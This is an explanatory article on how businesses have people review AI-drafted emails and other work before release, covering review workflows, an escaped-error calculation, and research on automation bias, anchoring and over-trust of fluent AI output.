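# Human review of AI-generated work before it reaches customers

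## What human review of AI-generated work involves

In human review of AI-generated work, a person checks what an AI system has written before a customer sees it. Businesses use it for emails, reports, web pages, advice and software code. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its output is a *draft* until *release*, when the work reaches a customer or the public. The *reviewer* checks the draft and can approve it, correct it, reject it or pass it to someone else.

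Staff at Octopus Energy, the UK's largest energy supplier, check AI-drafted replies to customers on a large scale. In 2024 they wrote about 35% of customer emails with an AI drafting tool called Magic Ink, according to *AI Adoption Case Study* (2024) by techUK, the British technology trade body. *Powering exceptional customer service*, a later account by the tool's maker, Kraken, puts the share at 60% and the time saved at up to four minutes per query. These are the vendor's own figures, but they explain the appeal of this approach, since checking a reply takes less time than writing one.

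### One email from draft to release

In an invented case, a customer has a fixed-price contract for gas and electricity with twelve weeks left. She emails her supplier to ask whether leaving now will cost her anything, and adds that someone on the phone told her last month that it would not. The supplier charges an exit fee of £75 per fuel, except in the last seven weeks of a contract.

Drafting starts from her email, her account record and the company's written guidance, and it ends with a reply that nobody has checked. *LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pilot of this process at a UK utility. AI components sorted incoming emails by subject, extracted their details, fetched the relevant help articles and customer records, and wrote replies to fit a company template. The project called each result a "silver" email, which a person had to refine into a "gold" one before it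 could be sent. In a very small trial, three people rated the system on 24 real emails. They found the sorting right every time and gave the replies average scores above 3 out of 5 on correctness and four other qualities. Replies with scores in that range still need editing. In the invented case, the draft cites the waiver and tells the customer she can leave free of charge.

Automated checks take a draft and the records behind it, and return the draft marked up. According to techUK, Magic Ink's check attaches a source to each fact it can verify and highlights the text it cannot. The exit-fee email might well pass such a check, because the contract's end date is right and the waiver exists. Its mistake is applying a seven-week waiver to a contract with twelve weeks left.

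*Routing* is the rule that determines which drafts a person reviews and who reviews them. Whether a draft goes into a reviewer's queue or through unreviewed is based on facts about the case, such as the subject, the money at stake and the customer's circumstances. This supplier routes anything about fees to a billing specialist.

The billing specialist receives the draft with the customer's message and account record, and has to decide what to do with it. He counts the weeks and corrects the reply to say that leaving now costs £150. He also notices that the draft doesn't address the phone call, so correcting the fee alone would not have made the email fit to send.

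He has no authority to waive a fee, so he escalates the case. *Escalation* means holding the release and passing a doubtful or serious case to someone with more expertise or authority. He sends the corrected draft and a note about the call to a team leader, who listens to the recording, hears the promise and decides to honour it. *Sign-off* is a named person's recorded acceptance of responsibility for releasing the work. The team leader signs off before the email goes out, and the record includes the team leader's name, the final text and the reason for the waiver.

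Feedback after release includes the customer's reply, any complaint and the reviewer's correction. It should lead to a change earlier in the process. For instance, the supplier could have its automated check compare the weeks left on a contract with the waiver period, so that the next such draft comes with a warning.

Other organisations arrange the same steps differently. At Citizens Advice, a British advice charity, an adviser helping a client puts a question to an AI assistant called Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources. According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a supervisor reviews that answer before the adviser sees it, and the adviser then speaks to the client. The developers' documentation, *Introducing Caddy*, describes the tool as meant for settings where experienced staff can verify the responses. The government's project page, *Caddy*, puts the time from question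 to validated answer at about four minutes.

### Monitoring, and systems with no reviewer

People often use "human in the loop" for arrangements that protect customers to very different degrees. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, reserves the phrase for systems in which a person validates or corrects the AI's proposal before it takes effect, as when software prepares a decision on a benefits claim and an official signs it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, a bank's software blocks a suspicious payment, and an analyst can reverse the block. A human *in command* sets the system's limits and audits its results without looking at each case. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes, which may be reasonable for a building's air conditioning.

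Review before release stops an error before the customer sees it, while monitoring may catch it only afterwards. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with monitoring at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For workers in the treatment group, an AI system answered standard enquiries directly. The workers could watch and take over, and software alerted them to chats that were going badly. Chats became shorter, but customers' ratings of the AI-eligible chats fell substantially. Human takeover preserved quality when the AI had met a problem beyond its abilities. It was less effective when the alert came because the customer was already frustrated, and workers also put less effort into those chats. The AI system dates from 2024, so the size of the fall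 is a poor guide to current models, but the difficulty of stepping in late depends less on the model. A reviewer who finds the same mistake in a draft doesn't have to win back an angry customer. However, the customer has to wait for the reviewer, so this kind of review is easier to arrange for email than for live chat.

Octopus Energy now uses both approaches. Octopus Energy (2026) reported that in a three-month trial, an assistant called Arlo handled about 8,000 emails a week, 4% of the company's UK total, on routine matters such as payment dates. Vulnerable customers, sensitive cases and complex complaints went straight to staff. In one example from *How Arlo, our AI assistant, is helping our humans help you*, Arlo replied within a minute to a customer's question about tariffs, quoting four prices and a contract end date. Staff monitor the messages, and a customer can reach a person by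 replying. Arlo's emails scored 76% for customer satisfaction, against 72% for comparable replies by staff. That is encouraging, but satisfaction is a weak test of accuracy, since the customer in the invented case would have been pleased with the uncorrected draft until the £150 appeared on her final bill.

Oversight commonly varies with the task. In *Beyond the Principle*, Ozturk and Hartzel (2026) studied eight organisations and found three set-ups: users verifying an AI's recommendations, people doing the core work with AI help at set checkpoints, and AI running a sequence of steps while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions. They argue that using one form of oversight for everything fails.

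### The errors a draft can hold

Reviewers have at least six kinds of error to look for. The examples are invented.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented fact or source | A consultant's report cites a market survey that nobody carried out. |
| Wrong figure | A payment reminder asks for £1,840 when the customer owes £1,480. |
| Misapplied rule | A shop's email offers a refund on a clearance item that its policy excludes. |
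| Omission | A travel agent's reply confirms a booking and leaves out the visa requirement. |
| Wrong tone | A bank's letter to a widow about her husband's account opens with "Great news!" |
| Disclosed private data | A letting agent's reply to one tenant mentions another tenant's arrears. |

Invented content is the best-known kind of error. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it confabulation in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and defines it as confidently stated but false content. The definition also covers output that contradicts the system's input or its own earlier statements. NIST attributes the problem to the way language models predict a likely next word, which can produce a true sentence or a false one. Content may also be only partly invented. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), in which experts assessed AI answers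 to scholarly questions, reports real references with made-up authors, journal names or identifiers.

Automated checks work fairly well against wrong figures and invented rules. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) measured both in AI-written documents for anti-money-laundering work. For a language model alone, the rate was 0.11 for inconsistent numbers and 0.14 for invented or misquoted policy. Supplying the model with retrieved evidence cut these rates to 0.06 and 0.05, and adding steps to verify and repair the text cut them to 0.03 and 0.02. A human reviewer would still find some errors. In *AI Output*, the audit practitioner Hom (2026) recommends checking totals, percentages and multi-step date calculations by hand when the work feeds into a decision or a report.

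A draft can correctly quote a real rule that is wrong for the case. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested chatbots on organisations' policies where several rules apply at once, and found four types of failure: answering the wrong part of a request, giving out conditional information before the condition was met, mixing protected details with permitted ones, and continuing when the chatbot should have withheld an answer or passed the case on. The highest error rate, 55.2%, was for releasing content too early. The exit-fee draft has much the same fault, because it grants a waiver before the customer has met the condition for it.

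Comparing each statement in a draft with a record will not find omissions. In the invented case, only a person who had read the customer's email noticed that the draft left out the phone call.

### Counting the errors that get through

The *error rate*, written p, is the share of drafts that contain an error that matters. Each business has to decide which errors matter, but a wrong fee does and a stray comma probably does not. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer identifies as faulty. An *escaped error* is one still in the work at release. *Overcorrection* is changing or rejecting a correct draft, as when a reviewer misremembers the waiver rule and deletes a waiver that the customer was due.

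Suppose that reviewers check all N drafts and properly fix every faulty one they identify. Counting each faulty draft once, the number that still reach customers is:

escaped errors = N × p × (1 − d)

A hypothetical company sends 10,000 emails a month. If 4% of the drafts are faulty (p) and reviewers catch 60% of those (d), they catch 240 of the 400 faulty drafts and release the other 160. Review cuts the share of faulty emails from 4% to 1.6%, which is a real gain, but it doesn't guarantee that any given email is free of faults.

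The company cannot work out any of this from its correction log, which shows only that reviewers corrected 240 emails. They would correct that many if p were 2.4% and they caught every faulty draft, or if p were 24% and they caught one in ten, in which case 2,160 faulty emails would go out. Published figures are ambiguous in the same way, since either accurate drafts or inattentive reviewers would produce high rates of unchanged text. Kraken reports that 89% of AI-drafted message content goes out unchanged, and the *Caddy* page reports that 80% of responses in a randomised trial were good enough to pass on without revision.

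The formula also leaves out overcorrection. In the example, if reviewers introduced a mistake into 1% of the 9,600 drafts that were already correct, another 96 faulty emails would go out, for a total of 256.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The formula also simplifies by treating p and d as independent, so that halving the error rate halves the escaped errors. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a study of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives reason to doubt this. Engineers automated the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators mostly had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

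Automation erodes the skill and knowledge that human operators need. Manual skill fades without use. So does knowledge of how a process behaves, because people develop it by acting and seeing the result, and recall it easily only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a novice by the time something goes wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.

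Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do. Bainbridge called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", since it is unclear on what basis a person is supposed to overrule it.

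More than three decades later, Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, found the problems unresolved and still contributing to accidents. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) extends the argument to people who supervise AI systems that produce text and other content. It would also apply to the billing specialist, who spotted the bad waiver because he had written hundreds of such replies himself. A successor who has only ever approved drafts may not know the rule well enough to question such a waiver.

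The analogy between a plant operator and an email reviewer has limits. An operator may have seconds to act, while a reviewer can stop and look up the rule, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. A reviewer also has to decide on every draft, which is more engaging than watching a dial that never moves, at least until approving becomes as automatic as filling in the log. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated suggestions and discount evidence against them, further encourages automatic approval.

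Suppose, in this example, that a better model cuts p from 4% to 1%. If reviewers still catch 60% of faulty drafts, escaped errors fall from 160 a month to 40. But faulty emails are now one in 100 instead of one in 25, and if reviewers' detection rate slips to 30% as a result, 70 errors get through. Customers are still much better off than before, but escaped errors have fallen proportionally less than faulty drafts. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training the humans who do.

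## Why people over-trust fluent AI output

A reviewer can distrust an AI system and still approve its mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as an attitude and over-reliance as the behaviour of accepting a wrong output or handing over a decision that a person should have kept. Trust encourages reliance, but so does the wish to save time. A billing specialist with ninety emails in his queue may think the drafting tool is unreliable and still approve its next draft after a glance. Asking staff how much they trust the tool is therefore a poor way to find out how well they check its output.

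People who review drafts over-trust them for four main reasons: checking takes effort, the first answer they see pulls their judgement towards it, a run of correct drafts builds trust, and they take polished or confident writing as a sign of accuracy. These causes tend to occur together at work. For example, a tired reviewer may be reading a fluent draft from a tool that has been right all morning. Experiments can sometimes separate their effects.

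### Errors of commission and omission

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, defines two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. An error of commission is following wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the exit-fee example, approving the waiver would have been an error of commission. Correcting the fee but overlooking the phone call would have been an error of omission, because neither the draft nor the automated check mentioned the call.

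When an AI tool misses something, people using it can be more likely to miss it too than if they had worked alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's success rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the group was small and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found a similar pattern in studies of people searching text, images and video, where some people looked only at what the AI had highlighted when the search was tiring.

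Drafting tools encourage the same habit. When Magic Ink highlights the text it cannot verify, a reviewer could easily assume that the rest of the email has been checked and that nothing is missing.

### Saving effort

A reviewer can finish the job by approving a draft, but objecting means finding the right figure, rewriting the paragraph and perhaps escalating the case. If people avoid effort, they should object less when corrections take more work.

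*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to mark the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong. Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure when they marked one incorrect.

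The workers who had to supply the right figure objected less often and missed more errors, but they also overcorrected less. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for factors such as age and time spent. Beck and colleagues interpret the results as a weak tendency to avoid work. The results are also consistent with another explanation, that having to produce the right figure makes people test their suspicions, so they drop false alarms along with some correct suspicions they can't resolve.

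The trade-off between overcorrecting and missing errors is different for a business than in the experiment, where four of the seven scored figures were wrong. If only 4% of drafts are faulty, reviewers have far more chances to spoil a good draft than to miss a bad one, so a small drop in the rate of overcorrection could prevent more mistakes than a larger rise in the rate of missed errors would add. Whether that is better overall depends on how serious each mistake is, since an unnecessary rewording wastes a minute but a missed £150 fee leads to a complaint.

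The experiment also suggests why effort goes to the wrong places. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. Wrong figures didn't make them slow down, so they couldn't save their effort for the cases that needed it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people also depend more on AI as the number of variables in a decision grows and when the evidence conflicts, which are the cases where a second opinion is worth most.

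### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper contrasts this with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the whole. Its three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

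Participants could choose to consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It included a short explanation with every answer.

In the first experiment, run in a laboratory with 359 people, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (the paper's abstract gives the loss as 15). These averages include the many puzzles for which participants never opened the chatbot. When they did open it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people in such cases followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got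 the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

The 79.8% overstates the harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and the group without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure. It is also hard to know how many participants surrendered, because a person who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as one who copied the answer without thinking. A manager who wants to prevent wrong answers should care about this difference, even though it won't matter to the customer who receives one.

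Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some of that increase was justified, because their accuracy averaged about 51% across the two kinds of puzzle, five points higher than in the group without a chatbot. But their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence after each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Answers that people felt surer about were still somewhat more likely to be correct, so a reviewer's confidence in a draft is some evidence of its quality, but weak evidence.

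The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%, though part of the fall may be because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. Time pressure did not clearly change how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). But across the three experiments, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without it. Similarly, a rushed reviewer might sense that something is off about an email but have no time to look up the contract.

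In the third experiment, with 450 people, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other half. Their accuracy on those puzzles rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, but they still followed wrong answers more than half the time.

Shaw and Nave offered the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which of them worked. Beck and colleagues tested money alone, promising a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers, and found no effect. This suggests that feedback may have done more, but the evidence is thin because the tasks were different and most workers could expect to miss out on the bonus. The distinction matters because reviewers seldom learn within seconds whether an approval was right, and may never find out.

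These participants were solving puzzles that psychologists chose because they mislead people, not reviewing business drafts. They had no records to check an answer against and hadn't been asked to find mistakes. A billing specialist has the contract open and a professional duty to get the fee right, which should help. But he also reads drafts all day, and nearly all of them are correct, which probably makes him less alert to errors. The effect could be much larger or smaller for reviewers like him.

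### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information a person sees. It differs from laziness, because someone can work hard on a case and still reach a judgment too close to that first information.

Psychologists measure it by asking for a judgement before and after advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then the weight of advice is:

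weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, an AI system puts it at 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it completely.

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make this type of estimate for 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's predictions. In a statistical model of their final answers, the AI's prediction carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate, and its weight grew under time pressure. More experienced experts relied less on the AI's prediction.

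Moving towards advice is often sensible. If the advice is independent and about as good as one's own judgement, giving it half the weight is roughly rational. The pathologists performed better overall with the AI than without it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, which is too little. Anchoring does harm when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice. The researchers therefore also counted the cases in which an expert was right alone but changed to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's, which happened at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

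Reviewers of drafts are in a weaker position than these pathologists, because they usually see the draft's answer before making an estimate of their own. A specialist who opens the exit-fee email reads that the customer can leave free of charge and then looks for the rule behind it. He finds that the waiver exists and that the contract is close to its end, and both facts seem to confirm the draft. If he had worked out the fee from the customer's question before reading the draft, he would have arrived at £150 and noticed the conflict straight away. Ziadeh and Knoche report evidence that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

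### A run of correct drafts

People reasonably trust a source that has been right before. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) built up this trust on purpose. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

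| Radiologists' experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated an image as more suspicious than it was.

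All of these figures come from readings with a suggestion, so they do not measure how accurate the same radiologists would have been alone on the same images. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment shows that specialists can follow wrong advice on a task from their own field, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

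It also doesn't isolate the effect of the opening run, because every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first. Beck and colleagues isolated that effect on a smaller scale. They showed some workers three correct figures first and the rest three wrong ones, which made no meaningful difference to how the workers handled the next seven. The researchers suggest that people may arrive with a firm opinion of AI that a few examples cannot change, or may judge each case separately. Shaw and Nave's participants kept following a chatbot that was wrong half the time, which also shows that people can over-trust AI that hasn't done well on the task at hand.

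A reviewer sees far more than three correct answers. If faults are scattered at random, an error rate of p gives an average run of (1 − p)/p correct drafts between faulty ones, which is 24 drafts when p is 4% and 99 when p is 1%. After such a run, a reviewer can reasonably expect the next draft to be correct, but that expectation also discourages the checking that would catch a faulty one. Experiments with three or ten opening examples cannot show how months of such runs affect people, although Bainbridge's account of plant operators gives reason to worry.

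### Polish and a confident tone

When people write, sloppy prose is often a clue to sloppy work. A colleague who rushed a reply may leave typos in it, and one who isn't sure of a rule tends to hedge. This clue is much weaker in text from language models, which can be equally smooth whether or not the facts are right. The faulty exit-fee email would have had perfect grammar, the company's usual greeting and a correctly named waiver.

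Testing whether an answer's style misleads readers requires changing the style without changing the answer's accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. Members of the public saw each question with an AI system's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They were told not to look anything up in the trivia part, and few knew enough about the exam subjects to judge those answers independently.

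One experiment tested the same answers in nine styles with 179 people. Each response opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Different people saw the same question in different styles. People were more confident in an answer the more certainty it expressed. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least.

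Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's", though few writers would intend much difference between the two.

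Readers are right to respond to tone when it carries information, but the models' usual wording in these experiments carried little. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers separated right from wrong fairly well, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.6 on the same measure. People's judgements improved when the researchers selected cases in which the expressed certainty matched the internal probability. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but the finding about how readers react to wording doesn't depend on how good the model is.

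These experiments varied expressed certainty and length, which are not quite the same as fluency. A longer explanation looks more thorough but also contains more reasons, and the unsure versions sometimes added grounds for doubt. Neither study compared a polished draft with a clumsy one containing the same mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues argue from related research that people confuse stylistic polish with reliability, but they did not test this. In a review covering physicians, Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent and assured language worsens automation bias, but adds that none of the reviewed studies tested this directly.

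The evidence that a confident tone and greater length raise lay readers' confidence in answers they cannot check is much stronger than the evidence that fluent prose makes professionals who can check the customer's file miss more errors. The second claim may well be true, particularly if reviewers assume from a smooth draft that they don't need to open the file.

### Algorithm aversion and realistic tasks

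Some research suggests that people can also trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described *algorithm aversion* in 2015 as the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms people overall. Shaw and Nave discussed it alongside later work on "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on structured tasks. A reviewer who has lost faith in a drafting tool is likely to overcorrect.

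Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors may have under-used a good system. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, either with ordinary reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Two proposed explanations, neither of which the trial tested, are that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions and that they wrote poor prompts.

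Aversion and over-trust can both arise because only errors that somebody notices can damage trust. A reviewer who has to rely on their own checking notices errors at a rate of p × d. In the earlier example, that is about one draft in 42 with the first model (4% × 60%), and one in 333 with the better model and less careful checking (1% × 30%). The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but to the reviewer it seems to make an eighth as many. One glaring error might correct that impression or overcorrect it into aversion.

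It is also unclear how far laboratory results apply to people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the nine, five recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, one more than the stated count.) All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

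This is a serious objection to using the puzzle experiments to predict what happens in the workplace. But the experiments are still relevant evidence, because a count of 13 or so studies is a poor guide to how large the effects were, and the systems in the survey mostly supported data analysis. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts doing a familiar task, and they often followed wrong suggestions, though no patient's care was at stake. The pathologists' 7% is more reassuring, but it counts only the cases where an expert gave up a correct answer, and leaves out those where the AI's mistake matched the expert's own.

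People over-trust human experts too. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A reviewer who approves a fluent AI draft without checking it carefully might do the same with a draft from a well-regarded colleague, so a fair test of AI drafting would compare the errors that reviewers miss in both.

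## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

A reviewer can fail by approving a faulty draft or by overcorrecting a good one. Telling reviewers to be stricter reduces missed errors but increases overcorrection, because it makes them object more readily without making them better at telling good drafts from bad.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's strictness from their skill. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some suspicion and that faulty drafts arouse more on average. The levels overlap, since a correct email may cite an obscure rule and a faulty one may look routine. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold. Strictness is how low that threshold is, and skill is how much more suspicion faulty drafts arouse, on average, than correct ones.

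The hypothetical company sends 10,000 emails a month, 400 of them faulty. The example assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve within each group of drafts, faulty and correct, and that it averages 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) higher for faulty drafts. For the more skilled reviewer in the table, the gap is 2.5 standard deviations.

| Reviewer | Threshold, in standard deviations above the average correct draft | Faulty drafts caught, of 400 | Correct drafts objected to, of 9,600 |
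|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2.0 | 123 | 218 |
| Moderate | 1.5 | 200 | 641 |
| Strict | 1.0 | 277 | 1,523 |
| Moderate, more skilled | 1.5 | 337 | 641 |

A reviewer who moves from moderate to strict catches 77 more faulty emails but also objects to 882 more correct ones. The reviewer may then look up the rule, find that the draft was right, and leave it alone. Without that check, many of those correct emails will get worse. The skilled reviewer catches far more errors without objecting to more correct emails. That takes better knowledge or information, such as having the contract open, which a stricter instruction doesn't provide.

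In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers who had to supply the right figure missed more errors but overcorrected less, as we would expect if they had a higher threshold for making corrections.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. The sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI, but they also overcorrected more. They were more accurate overall, though most of the scored figures were wrong, which gave suspicious reviewers an advantage. The workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the AI-friendly half, so a business that ignores attitudes when it picks reviewers may end up with people who lean towards approving.

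### Slips, misapplied rules and bad advice

Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in which the figure had the wrong digits, and about 77% of those in which it was a real figure from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's emissions. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

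Workers caught fewer than half of the rule errors, which is worse than guessing, so most of them must have ignored the rule or misunderstood it. One table in the experiment contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two methods of counting emissions from purchased energy, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Poor knowledge of the rules therefore led workers both to miss errors and to change a correct figure. The size of the gap between error types is less certain, because no worker saw more than seven wrong figures and some tables were harder to read than others.

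The exit-fee email contains a rule error. A billing specialist should do much better than 31% on it, since he knows the rule and the online workers had first seen theirs only a few minutes earlier. The pattern still suggests that expertise helps a company most with rule errors, because a misapplied waiver looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know when it applies, while almost anyone can compare two numbers.

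Software reviewers face a similar difficulty, because a passed test, like a valid source link in an email, rules out only the errors it can detect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used an AI coding agent to write short functions, some of which were defective. The supplied tests caught some defects but missed others, called silent defects. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that people in a 36-person study of this kind were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of gathering evidence that would have revealed the fault.

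Biro and colleagues tested professionals on drafts much closer to what a business sends. In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists as a typo in a medication name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the mistaking of a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

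In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated replies that contained four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them (65%). On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty replies without edits, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty reply and still left the error in. Those replies would have appeared in a log of edits as reviewed and improved.

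Unlike the online workers, the physicians did not find the simple slip much easier to catch. Fifteen of them missed the ketoacidosis error, and the overall average implies that about 13 missed each of the others, including the misspelt drug name. One plausible reason is that Beck and colleagues' workers compared one number with one table, whereas the physicians read whole replies for their meaning, and a reader who knows which drug the writer meant can easily miss a misspelling.

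After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. These results are a strong reason not to assume that an expert's approval makes a draft safe, but they don't give a reliable detection rate. The exercise included only four errors, no real patient was waiting for a reply, and nobody measured how often the same physicians would overlook a blood clot when writing a reply from scratch.

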